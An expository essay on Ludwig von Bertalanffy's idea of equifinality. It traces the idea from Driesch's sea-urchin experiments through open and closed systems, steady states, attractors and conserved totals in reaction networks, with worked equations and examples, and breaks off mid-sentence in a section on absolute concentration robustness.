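# Equifinality, Open Systems and General System Theory

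## The problem Bertalanffy set out to solve

Equifinality means reaching the same final state from different starting conditions and by different routes. Biologists first observed it in embryos and in animals that regrow lost parts. A flatworm cut into pieces, for example, can become several whole flatworms, each grown from a different piece of tissue. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972) argued that this is not mysterious, because organisms are open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings. He held that if an open system settles into a steady state, that state does not depend on where the system started. He denied that closed systems, which exchange no matter, could do the same.

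Bertalanffy is best known for general system theory, but Drack (2015), in *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*, also counts him among the founders of theoretical biology and attributes the neglect of that early work largely to its being in German. Biologists of the time were arguing over mechanism and vitalism. Mechanists wanted to explain an organism by the physics and chemistry of its parts, while vitalists thought that something non-physical had to direct those parts. Bertalanffy accepted neither position. He credited the vitalist Hans Driesch with the most consistent criticism of mechanism and with bringing the idea of wholeness into science, but as Drack describes it, he thought the vitalists had asked the right questions and then gone outside science to answer them.

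The open-system idea appeared in print in 1939, in A. C. Burton's paper comparing the steady state with equilibrium in biology, and again in 1940, in Bertalanffy's "Der Organismus als physikalisches System betrachtet" ("The Organism Considered as Physical System"). In 1950 Bertalanffy made his case in English in two papers, *The Theory of Open Systems in Physics and Biology* and *An Outline of General System Theory*. His book *General System Theory* (1968), which most readers now cite, collects work from some thirty years and reprints the 1940 paper in translation, with its content unchanged. The best-known statement of his argument about equifinality is therefore nearly three decades older than the book.

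General system theory was Bertalanffy's programme for finding principles that apply to systems whatever they are made of. One example is a law of growth that fits bacteria, human populations and the number of publications in genetics. Open systems were his first illustration of the programme, and equifinality was the first general conclusion he drew from them.

### Driesch's sea urchins

The puzzle came from an experiment by Driesch that did not turn out as he expected. Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg and got half an embryo from the other. This fitted August Weismann's theory that each division of the nucleus gives different parts of the hereditary material to different cells, so that half the cells can build only half an animal. Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins, in work he first reported in 1891 and described again in his lectures *The Science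 and Philosophy of the Organism*, published in 1908. He shook the embryos hard at the two-cell stage, which in several of them killed one cell or separated the two, and watched how the surviving cell developed.

At first the isolated cell developed as Roux would have predicted. When a normal germ had sixteen cells, this one had eight, arranged in a hemisphere like half of a normal germ. By the evening of the first day it had about two hundred cells and its rim had begun to bend inwards. By the next morning it was a complete hollow ball of cells, smaller than usual, and was swimming about. Driesch still expected to find half a gut the day after, but he found a whole one, and then a small but whole larva.

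Driesch later got complete larvae from one of the first four cells, and from three of the four together. He also pressed eggs between glass plates, which forced the cells to divide in a flat sheet and gave nearly every nucleus different neighbours from those it would normally have. The eggs still became normal animals when he released them, which refuted Weismann's theory. Driesch was careful to note that not all embryos have this ability. Fish and newts have it, molluscs and segmented worms largely lack it, and the surviving cell of a frog's egg can make either half an embryo or a whole one, depending on whether the experimenter turns it over.

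Bertalanffy objected to Driesch's next step. Driesch supposed, for the sake of argument, that a machine inside the germ builds the larva, where "machine" means any "typical configuration of physical and of chemical constituents" that brings about a typical result. A piece of the germ can make a whole larva, so the piece must contain the whole machine. But so can slightly different pieces that overlap with it, and smaller ones, down to some limit. Every bit of the germ would then have to serve as every part of the machine, in many different machines at once. Driesch called this absurd and concluded that no arrangement of physical and chemical factors could account for development. He called the missing factor entelechy, a term he borrowed from Aristotle.

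This is a proof by elimination, as Driesch said. He had ruled out causes outside the germ, the breakdown of some complicated chemical compound, and the machine, which left entelechy. Such a proof works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and Bertalanffy's reply amounts to saying that Driesch had missed one.

### Who coined the word

Driesch certainly used the term "equifinality" before Bertalanffy. His lectures contain a section on the "equifinality of restitutions", where he cites a paper of his own from 1902, when Bertalanffy was an infant. The Psi Encyclopedia credits Driesch with the term, but Bionity, a science website, credits Bertalanffy.

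Driesch meant something narrower by equifinality than Bertalanffy did. His main example was *Tubularia*, a small polyp that can regrow its head. The new head starts as two rings of tentacle rudiments inside the stem, and Driesch cut away the outer ring soon after it had formed. Some polyps kept the remaining ring, pushed out the incomplete head and added what was missing afterwards. Others dissolved the remaining ring and began again, and still others split it in two. The start and end were the same, but the routes differed. Driesch assumed that some hidden difference, perhaps of age or metabolism, decided which route a polyp took. Bertalanffy's sense also covers different starts, which is what matters for halved embryos.

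The difference in meaning has caused a second confusion. Von Bertalanffy writes that equifinality led Driesch to vitalism, which is fair if the word covers the sea-urchin experiments. But Driesch based his proof of vitalism on the argument about the machine. He remarked that many people might take equifinality, in Driesch's own sense, for a proof of vitalism, but that he would not like to argue "in this easy way".

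### Isolated, closed and open systems

Understanding Bertalanffy's answer requires a few terms from physics. The state of a system is the set of values that describe it at a given moment, such as the amount of each substance in a flask of reacting chemicals. The initial condition is the state at the start. A parameter is a quantity that helps determine how the state changes but does not change with it, such as the rate constant of a reaction or the rate at which someone feeds in fresh material. Two flasks can have the same parameters but different initial conditions. Equifinality, roughly, means that the parameters determine the outcome regardless of the initial condition.

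Chemicals in a sealed flask are a closed system, because heat can pass through the glass but matter can't. With perfect insulation, no energy would cross the boundary either, and the flask would be an isolated system. A cup of coffee under a tight lid is also closed, since it loses heat but no water. Without the lid, vapour escapes and the cup becomes an open system. A candle flame is open too. Wax vapour and oxygen flow in, and carbon dioxide, water vapour and heat flow out, yet the flame keeps its shape even though none of the material in it stays for long.

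*Living systems and non-living systems* calls the comparison of living things with flames an old one, and mentions that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had classed organisms as "stationary systems", in which building up and breaking down balance.

Bertalanffy uses the term "closed system" inconsistently. In the 1940 paper, it means a system that no material enters or leaves. In a later chapter of the same book, it means one that physicists treat as isolated from its environment, a stricter condition. The distinction matters because the second law of thermodynamics takes a different form in each case, although both processes eventually stop. In an isolated system, entropy, loosely a measure of disorder, rises to its maximum, as when someone shakes a box of red and blue beads until the colours are thoroughly mixed. In a closed system at a fixed temperature and pressure, free energy, the part of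 the system's energy that is available for work, falls to the lowest level it can reach.

According to von Bertalanffy, physical chemistry had studied almost only closed systems, which run down to equilibrium. This did not surprise him, because open reaction systems are harder to set up and physicists had little reason to care about them. Industry had a few, such as the continuous fermentation that makes acetic acid. But every organism is an open system, because it eats, breathes and excretes, so he thought the standard formulas for chemical equilibrium were the wrong basis for an account of the organism as a whole.

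### Equilibrium and steady state

An adult animal and a sealed flask in which the reactions have finished both look much the same from one day to the next, but only the animal can keep doing work. Bertalanffy illustrated the difference by contrasting a closed reservoir with flowing water. The reservoir may hold a great deal of energy but cannot drive a motor, whereas water flowing through a mill can drive one for as long as the stream supplies more.

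The same holds in chemistry. Equilibrium is a time-independent state in which no net process runs and from which no work can be drawn. Molecules keep reacting, but each substance forms exactly as fast as it disappears. A steady state is also time-independent, but continuing flows through the system maintain it. Bertalanffy's German word for it was *Fliessgleichgewicht*, "flux equilibrium". A steady state ends when its supply is cut off, as when an animal starves or a candle runs out of wax, whereas a flask at equilibrium stays there without any supply.

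Von Bertalanffy thought that organisms avoid running down to equilibrium partly because many of their reactions are slow. Fast reactions do reach equilibrium inside the body, and his example is the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin in the blood. The complex carbon compounds in food and tissue are rich in energy but react slowly, releasing that energy only where enzymes speed up the reaction. This slowness leaves time for new material to arrive before the organism reaches equilibrium.

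An open system does not have to reach a steady state. The uncovered cup of coffee cools and dries out because nobody refills it. But where a steady state does exist, it can have the property that Driesch found so hard to explain. In a bath with the plug out and the tap running at a constant rate, the water drains faster the deeper it is, so the level moves towards the depth at which outflow matches inflow. A bath that starts too full sinks to that depth, and an empty one fills up to it (provided the walls are high enough). The tap and the drain determine the final level, regardless of how much water was there at the start.

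Driesch's list left out this alternative. He had assumed that a physical cause of the right outcome must be a structure already present in the germ, so each fragment would need a complete copy. Nothing in the bath corresponds to such a copy. Von Bertalanffy concluded that open systems must be equifinal insofar as they attain a steady state, and that equifinality therefore does not violate physical law.

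This seems to me a complete reply to the claim that physics cannot allow equifinality at all, since one physical example is enough to refute it. But it is a much weaker account of sea urchins.

Bertalanffy granted that general considerations of this kind do not explain any particular process of life. One difficulty is that he called an organism's state steady only as a first approximation, over short stretches of adult life, and an embryo is changing all the time. Another is that a larva has a shape, which a quantity like the water level in a bath cannot describe. Drack reports that Bertalanffy himself held that a three-dimensional form cannot be derived from concentrations alone, which is close to Driesch's objection to chemical theories of development.

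### Attractors and basins

Later mathematics has terms for this. A ball dropped into a round bowl rolls back and forth until friction brings it to rest at the bottom. The resting place is an attractor, a state (or set of states) towards which a system moves from all nearby starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead there, in this case the whole inside of the bowl. If the bowl had two hollows with a ridge between them, there would be two attractors, each with its own basin, and where the ball came to rest would depend largely on which side of the ridge it started.

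In these terms, the halved embryo and the whole egg are two starting points in one basin. The frog's egg, which can yield half an embryo or a whole one, may have started on either side of a ridge between two basins. This description applies whatever keeps the system going, and whether or not anything flows through it. The ball loses energy to friction but exchanges no matter with its surroundings, and it still reaches the bottom from every side of the bowl. Whether that counts against Bertalanffy depends on what he meant by equifinality.

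## What equifinality means exactly

Bertalanffy described equifinality loosely in several places but defined it exactly only once, in his 1940 paper. The loose description in the opening chapters of *General System Theory* covers both different starting conditions and different routes. The exact definition covers only different starting conditions, and it can apply to part of a system as well as to the whole. It does not specify whether the system is open or closed, so Bertalanffy had to argue separately that open systems are equifinal and closed ones are not.

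### The definition

Let Qᵢ be the amount of one element of a system, such as the concentration of a substance in a cell. Bertalanffy writes it as Qᵢ(x, y, z, t) because it may vary with position (x, y, z) and time t. The initial conditions are the amounts at t = 0, and the final values are those the amounts approach as time increases without limit, which he writes as t = ∞. A system is equifinal in a subset of its elements, Qⱼ, if the initial conditions Qᵢ(x, y, z, 0) can change without changing the final values Qⱼ(x, y, z, ∞). In a well-stirred vessel, the amounts do not vary with position, so the condition is that Qⱼ(∞) does not depend on the initial amount of any element.

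Whether a system is equifinal depends on which subset of its variables we consider. Suppose a sealed flask contains substance A, which turns irreversibly into substance B. However much A there was at first, none remains at the end, so the flask is equifinal in A. It is not equifinal in B, because the final amount of B equals the initial total of A and B.

Bertalanffy does not state how far the initial conditions may change. Suppose substances A and B turn into each other equally fast in a closed flask. Ten grams of A and no B end up as five grams of each, and so do ten grams of B and no A. If one such change were enough to establish equifinality, the flask would be equifinal in both substances. His argument that closed systems cannot be equifinal therefore needs a stricter definition, in which the final state must stay the same after any change to the initial conditions, including the addition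 of more material. No organism fully meets that standard, since Driesch's fragments made whole larvae only down to a certain size. In practice, a claim of equifinality is incomplete without the range of initial conditions that lead to the same final state, which is in effect the basin of attraction.

Equifinality also requires that a final value exist. Bertalanffy lists three possible outcomes for his equations: the amounts may grow without limit, settle into a steady state, or rise and fall periodically. Only the steady state gives each amount a fixed final value, so a system that reached the same cycle from every starting point would not meet his definition. Some later writers are more permissive. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses equifinality to mean the same result whatever the starting conditions, and the result need not be an end-state. Rubin,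 Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, stay closer to Bertalanffy. They equate equifinality with point attractors, which consist of a single state, and credit him with seeing the connection as early as 1928.

### One substance, two starts

Bertalanffy's simplest example is a vessel containing one substance. Fresh material flows in at a constant rate E, a reaction uses it up at a rate proportional to the amount present, and the products leave. The amount Q then changes at the rate

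dQ/dt = E − kQ

where k is the rate constant of the reaction. Take E as 10 grams an hour and k as 0.5 per hour. When the vessel holds 20 grams, the reaction uses up 10 grams an hour, which is exactly what flows in. With less than 20 grams, material arrives faster than the reaction can use it, and with more than 20 grams the reverse is true. The full solution is

Q(t) = E/k − (E/k − Q(0)) e^(−kt)

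and it gives these amounts, in grams, for an empty vessel and for one that starts with 50 grams:

| Hours | From 0 | From 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 31.0 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 20.2 | 0.3 |

Both vessels approach E/k, or 20 grams. The initial amount appears in the solution only multiplied by e^(−kt), which shrinks towards zero.

The gap never quite closes, so at any finite time two different starts still give two different amounts. Equifinality concerns the limit, where all starts give 20. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* misses this distinction. It treats the passage from many initial states to one final state as the mark of nonlinear systems, and allows linear systems only one-to-one transformations. This vessel is linear, and its transformation is one-to-one at any finite time but not in the limit.

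Different starting points converge on the same end point because the reaction uses up more when there is more to use. The inflow only determines where that end point lies. In the earlier example of a bath with the tap running, if a pump replaces the drain and removes water at exactly the rate the tap supplies it, however deep the water is, the level stays where it started. This bath is an open system in a steady state, but its final level depends entirely on its initial level. The case is contrived, because the slightest mismatch between the two rates would empty the bath or make it overflow, but it shows that a flow of matter is not sufficient for equifinality.

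### The theorem about open systems

To go beyond one substance, Bertalanffy uses a general equation:

∂Qᵢ/∂t = Tᵢ + Pᵢ

The left side is the rate at which an element changes at a given place. T is the rate at which transport brings it there, and P is the rate at which the system produces it, with losses counted as negative. For a human population, T is immigration minus emigration, and P is births minus deaths.

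He then considers only the case where T and P are linear, so that no amounts are squared or multiplied together, and do not depend explicitly on time. Standard methods give a solution with a steady part and a changing part, and the changing part fades to zero for suitable constants and boundary conditions. For the vessel that starts empty, the steady part is 20 and the changing part is −20e^(−0.5t). Bertalanffy's theorem is that if a solution of this form exists, its steady part does not depend on the initial conditions. Open systems "of the kind discussed" are therefore equifinal if they attain a steady state.

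If two copies of a system have the same parameters but different starting states, subtracting one copy's equation from the other's cancels the constant inflow. Because the remaining terms are linear, the result is an equation whose only variable is the gap between the copies. If every possible gap shrinks to zero over time, both copies must end in the same state.

But the form of the solution does not guarantee that every gap fades. The bath with the matched pump has a solution of the right form, in which the fading part is always zero, but it is not equifinal. Bertalanffy gives the condition that excludes such cases in another chapter of the book, where he writes the solutions as sums of terms containing e^(λt). The steady state is stable if every λ is negative (or, if complex, has a negative real part), but not if any λ is zero or positive. The one-substance vessel has λ = −0.5 and the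 bath with the pump has λ = 0. With this condition added, the theorem is correct for linear systems, although it then follows from the condition rather than from openness.

Bertalanffy has no general proof of equifinality for nonlinear systems. He admits that one is difficult because there are no general criteria for whether a steady state exists. Another difficulty is that a nonlinear system may have several steady states, and he notes elsewhere in the book that there will in general be several, some stable and some not. He nonetheless claims in the introductory chapter that open systems which attain a steady state "must show equifinality", and cites in support the same pages where he admits that he lacks a general proof.

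### Three substances in fixed proportions

Bertalanffy thought a slightly larger model came closer to biology. A cell takes up a simple sugar at a rate proportional to the difference between the concentration outside, X, and the concentration inside, x₁. Some of the sugar turns reversibly into a storage compound, x₂. Some breaks down irreversibly into a waste product, x₃, which leaves the cell at a rate proportional to its own concentration. With K₁ and K₂ as the constants for transport in and out, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ as those for the reactions, the equations are:

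dx₁/dt = K₁(X − x₁) − k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ − k₃x₁

dx₂/dt = k₁x₁ − k₂x₂

dx₃/dt = k₃x₁ − K₂x₃

In the steady state all three rates are zero. The equation for storage then gives x₂ = (k₁/k₂)x₁, and the equation for waste gives x₃ = (k₃/K₂)x₁, so the proportions are

x₁ : x₂ : x₃ = 1 : k₁/k₂ : k₃/K₂

The outside concentration does not appear in them. Suppose that k₁ is 3, K₂ is 2 and the other constants are 1. If X is 10, the cell settles at 5 units of sugar, 15 of storage compound and 2.5 of waste. If X is 20, uptake and all three amounts double, but the proportions stay the same.

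Bertalanffy calls this "self-regulation" and compares it to the way organisms keep their composition when their food supply or size changes. A change in a parameter changes the outcome but leaves one feature of it the same. In equifinality, which is easily confused with self-regulation, only the starting conditions change.

The model is also equifinal, as his own test for two interacting elements confirms. Both values of λ for sugar and storage have negative real parts if their sum is negative and their product positive. The sum is −(K₁ + k₁ + k₂ + k₃) and the product is k₂(K₁ + k₃), so both conditions hold when all the constants are positive. The waste adds λ = −K₂, which is also negative. If the cell is sealed and the breakdown stopped, K₁ and k₃ are zero, so the product is zero and so is one λ. Sugar and storage compound can then only turn into each other, and their total stays at its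 starting value.

### The theorem about closed systems

That fixed total is the basis of Bertalanffy's other theorem, which holds that a closed system cannot be equifinal with regard to all its elements. Matter neither enters nor leaves the system, so its total mass M stays constant and the final amounts must add up to M. If the system starts with a different total, the final amounts must add up to that total instead, so at least one of them must be different. In the flask where A and B turn into each other equally fast, 10 grams end up as 5 and 5, whereas 20 grams end up as 10 and 10.

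The argument about closed systems does not require linear equations, as the one about open systems does, but it does require the right conserved total. Bertalanffy gives this as "total mass or energy", but closed systems as he defines them can exchange heat, so only their mass is sure to stay the same. One could also dispute whether it is fair to compare closed flasks with different totals when nobody compares open vessels with different inflows.

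The words "with regard to all" are easy to overlook. According to the Union of International Associations' *Equifinality*, closed systems "cannot have equifinality", but the flask in which all the A turns into B is a counterexample. Bertalanffy himself encouraged this reading. In his introductory chapter he writes that the initial conditions unequivocally determine the final state of any closed system, and contrasts this with open systems. But the initial conditions determine the final state of the open vessel too, in the sense that a vessel starting from 50 grams can reach only one final state. The real contrast is between systems that reach different final states from different initial conditions and systems that reach the same one. His example, the motion of the planets, does not help, because an idealized planetary system never settles into a final state.

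Krippendorff gives a different account in the dictionary entry Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, reporting that Bertalanffy argued equifinality is typical of organisms but not of physical devices. He adds that computer models have blurred this distinction. Bertalanffy did contrast organisms with machine-like structures, whose processes follow a fixed path. But his theorems don't refer to life, and even a physical device as simple as a vessel with a steady inflow can be equifinal.

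### Direction without a pull from the future

Any process with a predictable end can look as if the end were guiding it. The equation for the one-substance vessel can be rearranged as

dQ/dt = 0.5 × (20 − Q)

Taken literally, this makes the present rate of filling depend on how far the vessel is from a state it will approach only in the distant future. Bertalanffy discusses an equation of the same form for animal growth, in which the formula for an animal's current length includes its final length.

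He denies that this involves any influence from the future. The final value is the ratio of two present quantities, the inflow and the rate constant, and the formula containing it is a rearrangement of one that refers only to present conditions. In his terms, there is no *vis a fronte*, a force pulling from in front, only *vires a tergo*, forces pushing from behind. One can check this by turning off the inflow after four hours. By then, the vessel that started empty has filled to 17.3 grams, at exactly the rate given by the formula with the 20 in it. Its contents then fall to zero. Since it never reached 20 grams, that future state cannot have caused anything.

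Bertalanffy and other writers had defined finality, or directedness towards an end, as the reverse of causality. Critics objected that something that exists cannot depend on something that does not exist yet. Bertalanffy answered that the reversed description is only another way of writing the causal one. He notes that physicists use such reversed formulas freely because nobody suspects a physical system of foresight, whereas biologists tended either to fear a hidden vitalism in them or to welcome them as proof of it.

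Because "directed" can mean so many things, he drew up a list of types of finality:

- Fitness, where an arrangement is useful for something, as fur is for keeping warm or thorns are for keeping cattle away.
- Direction towards a final state, in the sense just described.
- Direction that depends on structure, as in a machine, or in an eye that works like a camera. He puts feedback here, including the governor of a steam engine and much of the regulation of body temperature.
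- Equifinality.
- True purposiveness, where foresight of a goal guides the action. He considers this characteristic of human behaviour and connects it with language and concepts.

Bertalanffy grants that every system that reaches a time-independent condition shows direction towards a final state. This includes a sealed flask reaching equilibrium and a ball coming to rest in a bowl, so appearing to aim at a goal is not evidence of life or a mind. In his view, vitalists mistakenly explained structural direction and equifinality by foresight, which would require an embryo to have superhuman intelligence.

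Equifinality was supposed to account for the kinds of regulation that no ready-made structure could explain, such as the recovery of a divided embryo. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, trace how it got its own place in the list. In 1949 Bertalanffy distinguished only direction towards a final state, equifinality and true purposiveness. A year later he added structural direction. This let him separate the feedback devices of cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in animals and machines, from the regulation he attributed to open systems.

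Drack and Pouvreau also point out that the types overlap. On Bertalanffy's own theory, an animal growing to a fixed size is both equifinal and directed towards a final state. The same is true of the one-substance vessel. Every equifinal system in his formal sense also approaches a final state, at least in the elements concerned, so equifinality is a special case of direction towards a final state. It adds the condition that different starting states lead to the same final state, but it does not introduce a goal or any means of detecting that the system has missed one.

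### Starts, routes and disturbances

People often use "equifinality" to make three claims at once: that a system reaches the same end from different starting points, by different routes, and after a disturbance. Bertalanffy's formal definition covers only different starting points. His loose description adds different routes, and a later chapter of *General System Theory* adds disturbances of the process.

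In von Bertalanffy's equations, the present state and the parameters determine what happens next, so there is exactly one route from each start. The two vessels take different routes to 20 grams, one rising and the other falling, only because they started with different amounts. Juarrero and Rubino's introduction to a reprint of his 1950 paper nevertheless describes equifinality entirely in terms of routes, as reaching the same final state along very different trajectories.

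The same start can sometimes lead to the same end by more than one route. Driesch's polyps seem to be an example, unless they differed in some hidden way, as he suspected. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, uses "plasticity" for reaching the same end from different starting points and "diversity" for reaching it in different ways. One example of diversity is the kidney tubule of a newt, which cells can build either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons. Bertalanffy's theorems give no reason to expect two such mechanisms to produce the same tubule. He also set aside systems whose behaviour depends on their past as well as their present state, such as magnetic materials that show hysteresis, and these are the systems in which the route can alter the end.

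A catalyst speeds up a reaction by providing another path for it, and this change of route can alter the final state of an open system but not that of a closed one. Bertalanffy himself notes that catalysts do not change a chemical equilibrium, whereas a steady state depends on which catalysts are present. If a catalyst doubled k in the one-substance vessel from 0.5 to 1, the final amount would fall from 20 grams to 10. This is hard to reconcile with his introductory chapter, where he writes that altering the process changes the final state of a closed system and that open systems are different.

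Recovery from a disturbance follows from equifinality only if the disturbance leaves the parameters as they were. Suppose someone tips 30 grams more material into the vessel after ten hours. The vessel then holds about 50 grams, which serves as a new starting amount, and the amount falls back towards 20. The same happens if the inflow doubles for an hour and then returns to normal. But if the inflow rises from 10 to 15 grams an hour and stays there, the vessel settles at 30 grams and remains there, since it has no mechanism for restoring the old amount.

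Recovery also does not imply equifinality over a wide range of starting states. In the bowl with two hollows, the ball returns to its hollow after a light tap but not after one that sends it over the ridge.

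## Whether closed systems lack equifinality

Under Bertalanffy's theorem, a closed system cannot be equifinal in all its elements. In *The Meaning of General System Theory*, the second chapter of his 1968 book, he makes the stronger claim that any change to the initial conditions or the process changes a closed system's final state. A flask containing two substances is enough to show that the first claim can hold when the second does not.

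Suppose substance A turns into B with a rate constant of 3 per hour, and B turns back into A with a rate constant of 1. The amount of A then changes at the rate

dA/dt = B − 3A

and the amount of B changes at the opposite rate. Net change stops when B = 3A. If the flask holds 4 grams in all, it ends with 1 gram of A and 3 of B, whether it started as pure A, pure B or an equal mixture. If it holds 8 grams, it ends with 2 and 6. The stronger claim is therefore false for any change that leaves the total alone, while the theorem is right about changes that alter the total.

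Replacing B with T − A, where T is the total, gives

dA/dt = T − 4A

which has the same form as Bertalanffy's equation for an open vessel with one substance, dQ/dt = E − kQ. The total appears where the inflow was, and A approaches T/4 just as Q approached E/k. There is still a real difference, because the inflow is a parameter and the total is part of the initial condition. Extra material tipped into the open vessel disappears over the next few hours, but in the closed flask it stays for good.

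The ratio of B to A is 3 whatever the total, so the closed flask is equifinal in this ratio. Von Bertalanffy treated constant proportions as a sign of self-regulation in his model of a cell as an open system. He acknowledged that closed systems have them too, and said only that theirs come from reversible reactions.

Not every closed reaction keeps such a simple ratio. If two molecules of A join to form a pair, A₂, equilibrium fixes A₂/A², not A₂/A. If this equilibrium constant is 1, a flask with 3 units of A in total ends with 1 unpaired unit and 1 pair, whereas a flask with 10 ends with 2 unpaired units and 4 pairs.

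### One equilibrium for each total

The A–B flask has only one resting state for a given total because its free energy has only one minimum. In an ideal mixture, where the molecules affect each other only by reacting, and at a constant temperature and volume, the free energy of the 4-gram flask above its minimum is (in suitable units)

F = A ln A + B ln(B/3)

This is 5.5 when the flask holds only A, 0.6 when it holds 2 grams of each, 0 at 1 and 3 grams, and 1.2 when it holds only B. The curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere, so it cannot have a second hollow. Combining the formula with the reaction rates gives

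dF/dt = −(3A − B) ln(3A/B)

The two factors after the minus sign are both positive when 3A is greater than B and both negative when 3A is smaller, so F falls except when B = 3A.

Shinar, Alon and Feinberg (2009), in *Sensitivity and Robustness in Chemical Reaction Networks*, give a general version of this result and credit it to Horn and Jackson. For each set of totals, a network with detailed balance has exactly one equilibrium in which all the substances are present. Detailed balance means that every reaction at equilibrium runs as fast as its reverse, and chemists commonly expect closed systems in nature to have this property.

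Their example is a simple model of how a cell switches on a gene. Protein A forms pairs, a pair binds to a stretch of DNA, B, and the resulting compound recruits an enzyme, C, that transcribes the gene. The model has six substances, counting the compounds, but only three conserved totals, one each for A, B and C. These totals determine all six final amounts. If someone opens the vessel, adds more of A, B and C and seals it again, the system settles at a different equilibrium.

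Shinar and colleagues also calculated how much the final amounts must change when a total changes. They define a substance's sensitivity as the percentage change in its final amount for a 1 per cent change in a total, using the total with the largest effect. In the gene model, the sensitivity is at least 1/6 for unpaired A and at least 1/3 for each of the other five substances, whatever the rate constants. The general formula gives a lower limit above zero for every substance in every network of this class.

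This goes further than Bertalanffy's theorem. In a closed mixture with detailed balance, no substance has a final amount independent of the totals. The earlier counterexample, a flask in which all the A turns irreversibly into B, is an exception only because it has no reverse reaction. In a real flask, a little B always turns back into A. With a forward rate constant of 3,000 and a backward one of 1, one part in 3,001 remains as A, and that remainder doubles if the total doubles. So the popular claim that closed systems cannot be equifinal is nearly true for changes in the total, but wrong for all other changes.

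Some closed systems end in different states even with the same totals. If B can form only through the reaction A + B ⇌ 2B, a flask that starts without any B stays pure A. This is consistent with the uniqueness result, which covers only equilibria in which every substance is present. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can also remain unchanged at room temperature, far from equilibrium, until a spark sets off the reaction.

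Other exceptions arise because the mixture is not ideal. A sealed bottle of very clean water a few degrees below freezing may contain liquid or ice, depending on its history. The liquid is metastable, which means that it survives small disturbances even though ice has a lower free energy, but a seed crystal is enough to freeze it. The density of glass also depends on its history. Glass forms when a melt cools so fast that its molecules stop rearranging before they can crystallize, and its density depends on how fast it cooled. Bertalanffy's claim that a change in the process changes the final state is correct for glass, but only because glass has not reached equilibrium.

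### The cooling cup

A cup of coffee under a tight lid is closed to matter, yet it ends at room temperature whether it started at 90 °C or at 5 °C. To a good approximation, its temperature changes in proportion to the difference between it and the room:

d(temperature)/dt = k × (room temperature − temperature)

This equation is the same as the one for the one-substance vessel. The mass of the coffee still depends on how much someone poured in, so the theorem holds if it refers to mass, but it fails if it refers to energy, because heat escapes even with the lid on.

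A perfect thermos flask would lack equifinality. Its insulation would conserve the total energy of the contents, so their final temperature would depend on their starting temperatures. If someone mixes equal amounts of water at 80 °C and 20 °C in it, the mixture ends at 50 °C, but if the hotter water starts at 90 °C, the mixture ends at 55 °C.

One could reply that Bertalanffy meant isolated systems, since he sometimes used "closed" in that sense and said that the law that entropy must rise to a maximum applies to closed systems. That law does not hold for the coffee alone. When 250 grams of coffee cools from 90 °C to 20 °C, its entropy falls by about 224 joules per kelvin, while the room's rises by about 250.

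Under this reading, the cup is no longer a counterexample to his claim, but most of the chemistry he wanted to compare with organisms is also excluded, since ordinary reaction vessels exchange heat. In the 1940 paper he also defines equilibrium by minimum free energy, which is the condition for a vessel held at a constant temperature. Even under this reading, the claim holds only in part, because two isolated flasks with the same energy and the same totals normally end with the same temperature and composition, although the exact motions of their molecules never converge.

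### Equilibria and attractors

Rubin and colleagues defend Bertalanffy in another way. They distinguish thermodynamic equilibrium from a dynamical attractor, and they credit him with recognizing that the equilibria of closed systems are not attractors. They argue that closed systems lack the continuing dissipation or outside driving needed to pull them towards a particular state.

Attractors and equilibria are different concepts. The steady state of the one-substance vessel is an attractor but not an equilibrium, and the bath whose pump exactly matches the tap has steady states that are neither attractors nor equilibria.

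A state can be both an equilibrium and an attractor. A cup of coffee at room temperature is at equilibrium with the room, and coffee slightly warmer or cooler returns to that temperature with nothing driving it. A system has to lose free energy to reach an attractor, but it need not keep losing it once there.

The A–B flask offers better support for their conclusion. If someone adds 0.1 gram to the flask after it has settled at 1 gram of A and 3 of B, it moves to 1.025 and 3.075 and stays there. Only starting points with the same total lead to the original state, so that state is not an attractor if states with other totals count as nearby. The equilibria form a line, one for each total, and the flask settles at the one that matches its total. The conserved total prevents each equilibrium from being an attractor, and driving the system from outside would not change this unless it also stopped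 the total from being conserved.

### Conserved totals in open systems

Rubin and colleagues say that open systems generally lack the conservation laws of closed ones. This is true of a vessel in which everything flows in and out, but many open systems keep some of their material. A cell takes in food and releases waste, but its enzymes mostly stay inside and return to their original form after each reaction.

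Suppose 2 units of food molecules, S, flow into a vessel every hour. S binds to free enzyme, E, at the rate S × E, forming a complex, C. The complex either splits back into S and E, at the rate 2C, or releases a finished product and frees the enzyme, at the rate C. The product then leaves the vessel. In the steady state, product must be released as fast as food flows in, so C = 2. The complex must also form as fast as it breaks up by both routes, so S × E = 3C = 6. Since no enzyme enters or leaves, E + C stays at its starting value.

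If the vessel starts with 4 units of enzyme in total, it ends with 2 units of free enzyme and 3 of food. If it starts with 8, it ends with 6 units of free enzyme and 1 of food. With 2 or fewer, the enzyme cannot process food as fast as it enters, so food accumulates without limit. Matter flows through this vessel continuously and it reaches a stable steady state, but it is equifinal only in the complex and the product. The system as a whole fails Bertalanffy's definition, just as the sealed flask does.

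His second theorem is therefore about conservation, and sealing a vessel is only the most obvious way to create a conserved total. If a system, open or closed, has a conserved total that can differ between starting states, the elements that make up that total cannot all be equifinal.

The timescale also matters. Cells make and break down their enzymes, so the total amount of enzyme is constant for minutes but perhaps not for days. Shinar and colleagues describe fast reactions in the cell settling to an equilibrium, which then shifts as new proteins and small molecules slowly arrive. If production and breakdown bring the enzyme to a steady level, the dependence on its starting amount disappears over the longer period.

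### Absolute concentration robustness

A conserved total prevents the elements from all being equifinal, but one of them still can be. Guy Shinar and Martin Feinberg described a large class of such cases in *Structural Sources of Robustness in Biochemical Reaction Networks* (2010). A substance has absolute concentration robustness if its concentration is the same in every steady state in which all the substances are present, whatever the totals.

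Anderson, Enciso and Johnston (2013), in *Stochastic analysis of biochemical reaction networks with absolute concentration robustness*, work through a very small example. A is the active form of a protein and B the inactive form:

A + B → 2B, with rate constant α

B → A, with rate constant β

B thus converts A into more B, and also turns back into A. The amount of A changes at the rate

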